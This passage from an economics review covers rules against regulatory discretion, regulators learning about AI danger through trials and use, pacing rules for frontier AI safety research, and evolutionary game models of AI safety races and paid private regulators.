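Puller describes several cases in which companies seem to have acted on the incentive to raise rivals' costs. Whirlpool invested heavily in more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules. A vice-president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool was using regulation to gain an advantage. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and spent more than $400 million on replacements, which smaller manufacturers were far behind in developing.

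In 1991, Unocal told California's air regulator that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing their gasoline, but did not mention that it had applied for a patent. The state's new standard overlapped with the patent, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents per gallon from rival refiners that infringed it.

DuPont had a reason to support limits on a product it sold, since it also had the replacement. Perlman's *For Safety or Profit?* presents a formal model of when firms will seek stricter standards on their own products, and an empirical study of health and safety rules. Firms in the model get the rules they want by choosing what scientific information to provide. This gives them a second way to influence the standard, through what the regulator believes, which firms in Puller's game lack because the regulator there sees every company's technology for itself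 and cannot be misled.

None of these cases proves that the companies did the research because they wanted tighter rules. Whirlpool may have wanted to sell efficient refrigerators and noticed the regulatory advantage later. Puller says a proper test would need companies facing regulators with different degrees of commitment, and he leaves it to future work.

### Rules against discretion

Puller concludes that when a few companies compete, a regulator does not necessarily do better by committing to a rule than by keeping its discretion, although economists often assume that it does. His strongest result is for companies with different compliance costs.

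He fixes one company's cost parameter at 0.25 and raises the other's. At first the low-cost company has almost no reason to do more research, because the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the high-cost company competitive. The US Department of Energy had a similar worry in 1998, when it considered requiring all refrigerators to match the most efficient manufacturer's. When the high-cost company's parameter reaches about 0.6, the low-cost company does enough research to make a very strict standard worthwhile, even though that standard drives its rival out of the market. Once the parameter is very high, the regulator doesn't regulate at all.

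Between 0.55 and 0.75, the low-cost company does more research under a revising regulator than under a committed one. Discretion therefore beats rules on research, but the result doesn't show that it improves welfare, and in most of that range the regulator ends up creating a monopoly. Puller also warns that the outcomes are sensitive to the cost and demand functions he chose, and he doesn't try to generalise them.

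The value of commitment also depends on what the regulator commits to. In Puller's comparison, it commits to a single number. Freixas and colleagues consider a planner that commits to a procedure for revising its scheme, and they point out that this planner can never do worse than one with no commitment, because it could promise to do exactly what it would have done anyway. The same argument applies to Puller's regulator, which could publish a formula for how much the standard will rise when a company demonstrates a cheaper method. Discretion can therefore beat a rigid rule, but not a flexible rule that the regulator is able to write down and keep.

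The results would also change if the regulator charged for harm instead of setting a standard. With an emissions tax, Puller expects innovation to lead the regulator to lower the tax, so the innovator pays less, but so do its rivals. Datta and Somanathan (2016), in *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment*, find a case in which a tax produces no research but a quota can, when each extra unit costs the same to produce with the dirty technology.

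### Threats the regulator may not carry out

The possibility that the regulator will tighten the requirement lies between a firm promise and complete freedom. According to *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, a government may sometimes do best to regulate with a probability between zero and one, and this threat can be credible without any commitment.

A regulator can credibly threaten to keep a requirement with some probability if it is indifferent between keeping and relaxing it, because it then has no reason to depart from those odds. This can happen in the invented case of the full test and the light check when the regulator decides without seeing the developer's spending. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, the developer spends High with probability 4/5 and the regulator keeps the full test with probability 1/4. Keeping and relaxing the test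 are then both worth 6.2 to the regulator, and High and Low are both worth 6.75 to the developer. The regulator gets less than the 8 it would get from a binding promise, but not seeing the spending leaves it much better off than seeing it first, which would give it only 3.

Companies can also affect the odds that a standard tightens. *Green Technology Development and Adoption* (Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf, 2016) models an agency that is more likely to impose a stricter standard when more firms can meet it, because the agency takes their success as evidence that the standard is feasible. A company therefore has more reason to prepare if it expects many others to adopt the technology.

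Expectations alone can therefore decide the outcome. In *Emission caps and investment in green technologies* (Biais and Landier, 2025), one firm's investment makes further investment cheaper. If firms expect the government to cap emissions, they invest a lot, costs fall and the government becomes willing to impose the cap. Firms that expect no cap invest little, so green technology stays expensive and the government does not impose one. Leaked research helps make the cap affordable in this model, whereas in Puller's model it removes the advantage over rivals that led companies to do the research.

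### Capability milestones and safety research

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes safety "buffers" for AI, modelled on the capital that regulators require banks to hold. Riskier systems would face more testing, more audits and tighter limits on use. Mehta warns that if stricter buffers apply only after a developer passes a capability milestone, developers may conceal their progress or race to cross the milestone sooner.

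Mehta's remedies include gradual increases, audits with penalties for misreporting, and buffers that depend on recent trends. Requirements would tighten when the whole sector advances quickly and relax when it slows. Basing the requirement on the whole sector should weaken the ratchet effect. In the earlier illustration, research by one developer out of ten would raise a common requirement only from 0.5 to about 0.53, and the researcher's compliance cost would fall from 0.25 to 0.14. But Mehta also wants certain test results to tighten controls immediately, and a developer would still have a reason to hide those. He presents a policy design, without a game or an experiment to show how strong these incentives would be.

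In Puller's research, the regulator tightens the standard because compliance has become cheaper. Mehta's capability milestones instead trigger stricter duties because the AI system may have become more dangerous, even if precautions have not become cheaper.

The one-developer illustration can include both if the benefit of the requirement is *bx*, where *b* measures how much the public needs the precaution. The regulator then sets *x* = *b*/*k*, and the developer's compliance cost is *b*²/(2*k*). Halving *k* doubles that cost, which is the ratchet effect. Doubling *b* quadruples it, so a developer has a stronger reason to hide a dangerous capability than to hide a cheap safety method. If research halves *b*, the cost falls by three quarters, from 0.25 to about 0.06.

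Safety research that speeds up a required evaluation lowers *k*, and the models of Puller and Yao fit this case well. A training method that makes an AI model less likely to assist in an attack lowers *b*, and the developer would want the regulator to know about it. Research that uncovers a new danger raises *b*, and the regulator then revises the requirement because of new evidence. Some safety work also makes the product more attractive to buyers, as in the supply chain model of Laufer and colleagues, so the developer has a reason to do it whatever the regulator does. Puller's model excludes this by assuming that customers don't care.

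The developer gets credit for lowering *b* only if the regulator can tell that it has fallen. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of rules for pacing AI development, suggests that this may be hard. It tests several rules under ten assumptions about how well safety research works. Rules that moved computing power into safety research early reduced the risk most consistently, but the effect of a floor still varied from 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a ceiling on risk ranged from raising the probability of catastrophe by 24 points to lowering it by 74. According to the study, safety research is also hard to distinguish from capabilities research.

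A cautious regulator might therefore refuse to relax a requirement when a developer claims a safety improvement, but tighten it when compliance visibly becomes cheaper. The developer would then pay both for its safety research and for meeting the stricter requirement, even when the research had made the AI model less dangerous.

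## A regulator that learns about the danger as the technology spreads

A regulator that cannot tell how dangerous an AI model is can wait for evidence, watch what happens as people use the model, run a limited trial or ask the developer. Two regulators that start with the same estimate of the danger may need different rules if they expect to learn in different ways.

### Evidence that comes with time

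*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may be harmful, and if it is, a disaster will reveal this at a random time. From then on, the technology causes damage worth more than its output in every sector that still uses it. Most sectors would be better off switching back, but each has a probability η of being unable to.

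The regulator starts with a belief µ, the probability that a disaster will ever come. As long as nothing happens, µ falls at the rate

dµ/d*t* = −λµ(1 − µ)

where λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming. If λ is 0.1 per year and µ starts at 50%, ten quiet years lower it to about 27%.

A planner who wants the most output net of damage should move a sector to the new technology when

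Q_N − Q_O > µλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (*D* − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

This version assumes that the new technology suits every sector equally well. Q_N and Q_O are the output of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. ρ is the discount rate, and D is the damage per unit of new output. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens now and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by the resulting loss over all future years.

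For example, let Q_O be 1, Q_N 1.5, *D* 2 and η one half, with a discount rate of 5% and growth rates of 1% for the old technology and 3% for the new one. Switching gains 0.5 a year, and the loss from being unable to switch back is 25 + 75 = 100. With λ at 0.1, the planner should switch once µ is below 10%. If µ starts at 50% and the two outputs stay constant, it takes 22 quiet years to fall that far. If the new technology grows at 4% instead, the loss rises to 175, µ has to fall below 5.7%, and the wait is 28 years.

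A more promising technology can justify a slower rollout. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, and it makes delay less harmful because most of the benefits lie far in the future anyway. Growth also widens the technology's lead over the old one, which favours switching, but Acemoglu and Lensman prove that after some date the case for waiting is stronger. Their proof assumes that the damage exceeds the technology's output. When they relax that assumption, faster growth may speed up adoption.

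Sectors where the technology could do little harm should adopt it first, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace as confidence grows. Private firms adopt it too soon because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media platforms. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this. If the regulator cannot set such taxes, it may help to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough.

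This is a planner's problem. Firms respond to taxes and bans, but nobody can influence what the regulator learns, because in the model learning depends only on the passage of time. A disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so a year without one is equally reassuring even if nobody used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman adopt this assumption mostly for simplicity, but also argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use.

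### Evidence that comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using AI. His planner chooses a level of adoption *x*, between 0 and 1, in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, also causes greater damage *d*. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out after the first period with probability *x*, so only full adoption is certain to reveal whether it is.

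Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4, and the planner thinks there is a 35% chance that AI is harmful and values a second-period gain at 0.9 of a first-period gain. Full adoption has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4 in the first period. The planner withdraws AI if it proves harmful. There is a 65% chance that it proves harmless, in which case the planner keeps it and gains 1 in the second period. This adds 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 to the expected payoff, for a total of 0.185, so the planner should adopt AI everywhere despite expecting a loss at first.

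In general, full adoption is worthwhile if µ is at most (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), where δ is the discount factor of 0.9. (Gans's manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoff gives a plus.) In the example this limit is 39%, compared with 25% without any learning.

A small trial doesn't help Gans's planner. If AI were adopted at a level of 0.1, harm would show up only 10% of the time, so seeing no harm would hardly change the planner's estimate of the danger. In the example, adoption has to reach 0.38 before a first period without harm makes continuing worthwhile.

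These results assume that the planner can withdraw AI. If adoption is irreversible, Gans's planner has to keep whatever it adopted in the first period, so it is more cautious. With the same payoffs, a planner who put the chance of harm at 20% would adopt AI everywhere if it could withdraw it later, but only at a level of about 0.69 if it could not. In that case, the level drops to about 0.47 when the chance of harm is 26%, and at 35% the planner adopts nothing.

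Gans calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning". If a laboratory could settle the question within the first period, the planner in the reversible example would wait, avoid the initial loss of 0.4 and expect 0.585 instead of 0.185. Both models therefore support delay when tests can reveal the danger before release, but their recommendations differ when only wide use can reveal it. For instance, an evaluation might show whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack, but it is a poor way to find out how the model will affect employment.

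Developers like the argument for learning from use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the only appropriate way to deal with the risks is to "ship product and learn". Gans's model gives that view some support, but only for a planner who counts the damage to everyone and withdraws the product on learning that it is harmful. A developer that earns *b* and bears little of the damage *d* would want full adoption whatever it expected to learn. Gans's model, again a planner's problem, does not include such a developer.

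### A limited trial, then a decision

A trial can be worthwhile if a small group of users reveals a lot. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and add a developer with its own beliefs about the danger. The developer can sell an AI system to *m* of the *N* people in the population, watch the results and then decide on full release. The trial produces information with probability (*m*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes information certain and α is less than 1, so the first users are the most informative.

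When the expected harm is too high for immediate release, the best trial has

*m* = κ(αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

users, up to a maximum of κ. Λ compares the expected future gain from the information with the expected loss from letting one more person use the system now. Take a population of 10 million, a κ of 1 million and an α of one half. If Λ is 0.1 by the regulator's estimate, the trial should have 250,000 users and a 50% chance of producing information. A developer that puts Λ at 0.16 would want 640,000 users.

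The developer's Λ is higher because it bears little of the harm to other people and because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is more optimistic than the regulator. If both had the same beliefs, taxing the developer for all the harm that occurs would lead it to make the socially best choice. But the tax can fail when the developer is more optimistic. Suppose a release would earn 10, and the regulator expects harm of 12 while the developer expects only 6. The developer expects to keep 4 after paying the tax, so it goes ahead with a release that the regulator expects to leave society worse off by 2.

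The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance for the harm it expects. But the tax will only lead to a trial of the right size if it corrects for the developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe. If the regulator asks, the developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because a pessimistic developer pays less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two stages. First, the regulator either allows full release or limits the developer to a trial of a set size. After seeing the trial's results, it either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer that is more optimistic than the regulator will want to sell as many licences as the limit allows. Limited liability weakens a tax on harm because it protects the developer from paying for very large damages.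 In the March 2025 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues show that the two-stage rule still works in that case.

This model is a game because the developer chooses its price and number of users after seeing the rule, and it knows something the regulator does not. The regulator makes no promise about the second stage but decides once the trial results arrive, and the developer anticipates this. In the ratchet models, the regulator's freedom to decide later discouraged research, but here the developer has no private method to hide and can influence the results only through the size of the trial.

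This conclusion depends on those trial results being public and honest, and on developers being more optimistic than the regulator. A developer that privately feared the worst might test on fewer people than the limit allows, and the regulator would learn too little. Guerreiro and colleagues state that "socially best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is justified, the rule holds back a useful product.

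The conclusion of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* has changed over time. In the December 2023 version, neither requiring approval nor mandating tests was enough to reach the social optimum. The later versions combine the two, with approval depending on the test results.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their model, people often found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave only limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. This example shows that a developer may choose to run a trial on its own initiative, as their model predicts for a developer that bears some of the harm, though the trial may not have been the size a regulator would have chosen.

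### What the developer already knows

A regulator might not need a trial if the developer already knows how dangerous its model is, but the regulator then has to get the developer to tell the truth. Callander and Li (2024) study this problem in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, they find that competition between firms makes it harder for a regulator to get reliable information, which makes the regulator less likely to approve beneficial innovations.

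An invented example shows one way this could happen. A developer knows whether its new model is dangerous, while the regulator thinks the chance is 50%. Approval earns the developer 4, but if an approved model is dangerous, a scandal follows and the industry loses 6 in future profits. A developer with no rivals would bear that whole loss and end up 2 worse off, so it admits when a model is dangerous, and the regulator can believe the developer when it calls a model safe.

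Now suppose a rival has half of the future market. The developer still earns 4 from approval but bears only 3 of the loss, so it calls its model safe whether or not it is, and the regulator learns nothing from the claim. If a safe model is worth 5 to the public and a dangerous one is worth −10, approval has an expected value of −2.5, so the regulator rejects safe models along with dangerous ones.

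Competition had a better effect in Puller's model, where it encouraged research, but his regulator could observe every company's technology directly. The more an AI regulator has to rely on what developers tell it, the less this result applies, and the more the regulator needs its own staff and access to the technology.

Both the regulator and the developers act strategically in this kind of model. The model assumes that the developer has the information the regulator wants, an assumption that fails for dangers the developer does not know about.

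### Quotas for a developer that learns in private

The developer may also learn during development, and the regulator may not know how much or how fast. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator knows how informative a trial of any size will be. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) drop this assumption and look for the rule with the highest worst-case payoff across all the ways the developer might learn. That rule is a hard quota, a limit on development that the developer cannot pay to exceed. Guerreiro and colleagues describe these quotas as a form of regulatory sandbox, an arrangement that lets companies try out products within set limits.

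To see why a quota protects the regulator, suppose each step of development is worth 2, which the developer collects. If the technology is dangerous, *x* steps do total harm of *x*²/2, so each step does more harm than the last. The developer pays for a third of the harm through fines and lawsuits. Both sides initially think there is a 25% chance that the technology is dangerous.

With no further information, the regulator would want to stop at step 8, where the expected harm of one more step, 0.25 × 8, equals its value of 2. The developer would go on to step 24, at an expected loss to society of 24. The loss is larger if mildly encouraging private evidence lowers the developer's estimate to 10%, because the developer then goes on to step 60, at an expected loss of 60. Its greater confidence is justified, but it still goes much too far because it bears only a third of the harm.

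With a quota of 8, society can expect to gain at least 8. The quota keeps the developer from overshooting after good news but still lets it stop early after bad news. A developer that learns that the danger is certain stops at step 6, which is better for the public than stopping at step 8. The regulator therefore has good reason to let the developer act on what it learns, as long as it stays within the quota.

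The quota should change when the regulator has evidence of its own. The same calculation gives a quota of 20 if that evidence lowers the regulator's estimate from 25% to 10%, and a quota of 4 if it raises the estimate to 50%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule as an adaptive speed limit. A regulator with no expertise can still protect the public with a fixed quota, but the quota will hold back many technologies that turn out to be safe.

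The regulator leads in this game. It must commit to the quota because a developer that reaches step 8 with good news will ask for more, and the regulator must be able to refuse unless its own evidence supports the request.

### Pacing AI when nobody knows how well safety research works

In the models discussed so far, the regulator learns how dangerous the technology is, but this knowledge does not make it safer. Safety research can reduce the danger, but a regulator may have to set its rules before it knows how well that research works. The economist Li Gan examines this problem in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

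His model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. A lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its hazard, the chance per month that it happens now, is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

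*F* is the capability of the newest model. The first term, *h*, is the danger of having such a model in the world for a month. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model, so it is zero during a pause. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. The unknown is the productivity of safety research, meaning how fast it adds to *S*.

Gan considers a regulator that wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard in every month, and the deadline limits how late each level of capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. The regulator has to choose a rule that keeps both promises for every value of productivity it cannot rule out.

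Gan takes his numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Regulation based on outside assessments of risk would lower that probability to 40%. Gan translates this reduction into a 12-month pause and uses it to set his central value for productivity. A rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan adds other assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months. His results therefore depend on a scenario, and he says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

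In the scenario, the ceiling is a combined hazard of 4.9% a month for three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, even if development had stopped. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times to bring it down to the ceiling. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the central productivity, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. But if productivity is below 57% (17.2/30) of the central value, no rule can satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline.

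Even 57% may not be enough, because the lab also has to develop its models. Gan's solution is for the lab to do only safety research for a year, then follow its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development work that would have needed half of its computing power needs only an eighth. The rest can go to safety research or to customers.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Loss of services to customers over five years | Probability of catastrophe at central productivity |
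|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% of central value | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 100% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual 5% for safety | 108% | 4.7% | 9% |

Under the first policy, customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan doesn't know whether any rule would work between 57% and 69%. The first policy would also need much higher productivity if early safety knowledge were less useful for later models. If half of that knowledge is lost along the way, the required productivity is 2.2 times the theoretical minimum, compared with 1.2 times in the main scenario.

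Learning first is usually also the best timing, because early knowledge protects everything that follows. Gan finds an exception when safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models and half of the early knowledge is lost. In that case, the best time for a 12-month pause is about nine months into the period. But no 12-month pause would then keep the hazard under the scenario's ceiling, so a regulator that had promised to keep to the ceiling could not use one.

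A regulator that cannot keep its promises on both risk and dates has to choose between them. If it keeps the ceiling on risk, the delay grows as productivity falls. In the scenario, slowing development just enough to stay under the ceiling takes 25 extra months at half the central productivity and 52 at a quarter. If the regulator instead fixes the shares of computing power, the dates are certain but the risk still depends on how well safety research works. If that research achieved nothing, minimum shares for customers and safety would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer at each dangerous level of capability.

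The ceiling also gives less protection than it seems to. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policies in the table do much better only because their hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

Much of this depends on the 75% figure. Gan also cites far lower forecasts, such as 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. He reports that a lower figure leaves the required productivity unchanged, but this is because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator that held its ceiling at 4.9% could keep both promises more easily if the danger were smaller.

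Gan's (2026) companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines whether the computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the development dates unchanged. If customers give up about two months' worth of services, mostly early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts there. Gan also finds that committing to constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, except when safety work also makes models more capable. So a regulator that is unsure how well safety research works may have little reason to wait before fixing those shares, even though it cannot yet promise a ceiling and a deadline.

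Both of Gan's papers study planning problems in which the lab follows the rule and the rival appears only as a limit on delay. If the regulator had to learn about productivity from the lab, the lab would have a reason to exaggerate it. A regulator that can rule out values below the central one can let the lab resume development after 7.5 months, while one that has to allow for 69% makes it wait a full year.

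### The power to act on what it learns

In all these models, the regulator is still able and willing to act when the evidence arrives. Acemoglu and Lensman recognize that some sectors may be unable to give up the technology, but their planner moves every other sector back to the old technology as soon as a disaster occurs. The two-stage rule works only if the regulator is willing and able to withdraw a product that people may already be using and paying for.

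A small chance that the planner will fail to withdraw AI after learning that it is harmful can reverse the case for learning from use. In Gans's example, a planner who saw a 35% chance of harm expected a gain of 0.185 from full adoption. Each failure to withdraw harmful AI lowers the second-period payoff by *d* − *b* = 3. If the planner fails with probability *f*, the expected gain falls to 0.185 − 0.9 × 0.35 × 3*f*, which is negative once *f* exceeds about 20%.

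In this calculation *f* is the same at every level of adoption. But *f* rises with adoption if wide use gives developers more political influence or makes the regulator reluctant to harm a large industry. In that case, the policy under which the regulator learns the most also leaves it least able to act on what it has learned.

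## Regulators whose conduct depends on how they are rewarded

A regulator may fail to act because careful checking costs money and it may earn just as much without it. In several evolutionary models, regulators therefore have their own costs and rewards, and they copy whatever behavior earns the most. These models build on an earlier model of a race between developers, which had no regulator.

### Which races need a regulator

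Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, describe two developers racing for the same prize, using a model they first published in 2020. Safe work costs *c* per step and moves at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves at speed *s*, which is greater than 1. The winner gets a prize *B*, or half of it if both finish together, and a safe developer needs *W* steps to get there. A developer that took risks may suffer a disaster, with probability *p*_r, and lose everything it earned. (The developers also share a small income at every step, which barely affects the results and which the figures here leave out.)

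Suppose *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5, *B*/*W* is 100 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Two safe developers each get half of 100 and pay 1, which leaves 49 per step. An unsafe developer with a safe rival finishes in two thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 per step. It keeps the prize 40% of the time, so it averages 60 per step. The safe rival gets nothing and loses 1 per step.

| | B works safely | B works unsafely |
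|---|---|---|
| A works safely | 49, 49 | −1, 60 |
| A works unsafely | 60, −1 | 30, 30 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. A safe developer would lose to an unsafe one even if safety cost nothing, so a subsidy that only covered the cost of safety, *c*, would not change the outcome.

Other values of *p*_r give different games. Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones if *p*_r is below 1 − 1/*s*. To work out what developers will do, Han and colleagues assume that they copy more successful rivals. When copying could end with everyone safe or everyone unsafe, it tends towards the choice that does better against a rival equally likely to be either. That choice is unsafe work if *p*_r is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). (Both formulas assume that *c* is small compared with the prize.)

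| Disaster risk when *s* is 1.5 | What developers do | What earns them most together | Sanctions on all unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Useful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |

Only the middle range, which later papers call the dilemma zone, needs a regulator. But a regulator can't tell whether a race is in that zone without knowing both *p*_r and *s*, and nobody knows either value when a technology is new. Han and colleagues therefore suggest voluntary pledges. Developers that pledge to work safely face sanctions if they break the pledge, and developers that refuse to pledge may take risks freely. A developer can then choose to work safely only if its rival has also pledged, which protects it from the −1. In their simulations, pledges produce more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, without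 suppressing risk-taking where it benefits the developers.

"Harmful" in the table means harmful to the developers' joint earnings. If unsafe work is four times as fast as safe work, the dilemma zone begins only at a risk of 75%, so a 50% chance of disaster counts as worth taking. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses roughly these values in an illustration about language models and finds that regulation would mostly be over-regulation. With the same prize as before, two unsafe developers would expect to earn 200 together, and two safe ones 98. But if a disaster also cost other people more than 204, about half of what the developers stood to win, safe development would be better for society. A separate calculation in the paper includes harm to outsiders and finds that regulation helps in a wider range of cases.

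### Paying private regulators

Someone has to catch unsafe developers in the dilemma zone. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require companies to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. The government sets the goals, and the private regulators compete to find good ways of testing whether developers meet them.

Bova and colleagues model a market with 50 regulators and 50 developers. A high-quality regulator invests in tests and staff and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time. A low-quality regulator catches nobody but receives a payoff 1 higher. After seeing which kind of regulator they face, developers choose how to work. Some always work safely, some always work unsafely, and some work safely only under a high-quality regulator. A developer that is caught must slow to a fraction φ of the safe speed, and φ is one half in the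 main case.

This now makes working safely the better choice against both safe and unsafe rivals. An unsafe developer with a safe rival previously had an expected payoff of 60. Under a high-quality regulator, it has a 40% chance of escaping and keeping that expected payoff. Otherwise, it continues at half the safe speed and wins one race in three, for an expected payoff of 33. Its average payoff is therefore 44, less than the 49 it would get from working safely.

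Without government money, however, no regulator has a reason to be high-quality. A flat payment to every regulator doesn't help, because the low-quality ones get it too. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A bounty pays the regulator an amount *g* for catching unsafe developers. "Vigilant" pay gives *g* to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that miss an unsafe developer. The table uses their value of 1.2 for *g* and sets a low-quality regulator's own profit at 0.

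| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant pay, high-quality | Vigilant pay, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the dilemma zone, developers learn to be safe only under a high-quality regulator. That regulator then catches nobody and collects no bounties, so it earns −1 while a low-quality regulator earns 0, however large the bounty is. Vigilant pay works because it rewards deterrence. Both regulators receive a payment *g* of 1.2. The high-quality regulator keeps it and earns 0.2 after costs, while the low-quality regulator has to give it back. Any *g* above 1, the extra cost of quality, makes high quality more profitable.

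The simulations with vigilant pay are less stable than this calculation suggests. When every regulator is high-quality, a developer that always works safely does as well as one that checks the regulator first, so checking can disappear by chance. A low-quality regulator then earns 1.2 and a high-quality one 0.2, so regulators lower their quality. Unsafe work returns until developers resume checking and regulators return to high quality. A much larger payment, above about 2.8, would make high quality worthwhile for regulators even when developers are always unsafe. Bova and colleagues advise against it unless the harm to outsiders is large, because the larger payment would also lead regulators to punish risk-taking in low-risk races.

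Bova and colleagues also compare a market of private regulators with a government that regulates directly and always invests in quality. The government removes all unsafe work from the dilemma zone, but outside it, the government over-regulates far more than the private regulators do. Private regulators give up when they can't deter developers, which Bova and colleagues count as an advantage when nobody knows the risk. But the comparison is not a fair test of public regulation, because the government can't relax a requirement that turns out to be unnecessary.

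Vigilant pay also requires the government to find out what its regulators missed. If it discovers only a share *q* of the misses, a low-quality regulator expects to keep 1.2 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 0.2 only if *q* is above 83%. If the government found a quarter of the misses, it would have to pay more than 4 per regulator instead of 1.2. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs strong public monitoring. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, participants in a workshop on regulatory markets concluded that governments still need clearer goals and more technical expertise to oversee private regulators.

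### Users who check the regulator

Regulators can also get income from sources other than governments. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds a population of users, who decide whether to adopt an AI system. Developers choose to work safely or unsafely, and regulators choose to be careful or careless. In the table, which uses the paper's main values, adoption brings the regulator 4, careful regulation costs 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs the regulator another 0.5. A user gains 4 from safe AI and 4ε from unsafe AI, where ε is negative if unsafe AI does the user more harm than good.

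| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Safe | Careful | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Adopts | Safe | Careless | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Careful | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Careless | 4ε | 4 | 4 |
| Refuses | Safe | Careful | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Refuses | Safe | Careless | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Refuses | Unsafe | Careful | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
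| Refuses | Unsafe | Careless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A careless regulator earns at least 0.5 more than a careful one whatever users and developers do, so careful regulation dies out. Raising the fine on developers can't prevent this, because the fine is not part of the regulator's payoff. Once nobody enforces the rules, unsafe work saves developers 0.5 and they all switch to it. Users then refuse AI if ε is negative and adopt unsafe AI if ε is positive.

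One remedy is to reward careful regulators for catching unsafe developers. Suppose that all users adopt AI and the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5. Regulators then do better by being careful only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe only while more than a third of regulators are careful. The two populations can therefore cycle. When many developers are unsafe, regulators become careful, which leads developers to become safe. Regulators then become careless, and developers become unsafe again.

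The reward is a bounty, yet it achieves more here than in the regulatory market because developers in this model can't see which kind of regulator they will face, so some get caught. But in simulations with 100 members in each population, the reward produced no trust when unsafe AI harmed users.

The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. A careless regulator then earns nothing. Suppose a share *x* of users behave this way, the rest refuse AI, and all developers are safe. A careful regulator then earns 4*x* − 0.5, which is more than a careless one earns when *x* is above one eighth. In the simulations, this behaviour by users led to careful regulation, safe development and widespread trust, with or without rewards for catching unsafe developers.

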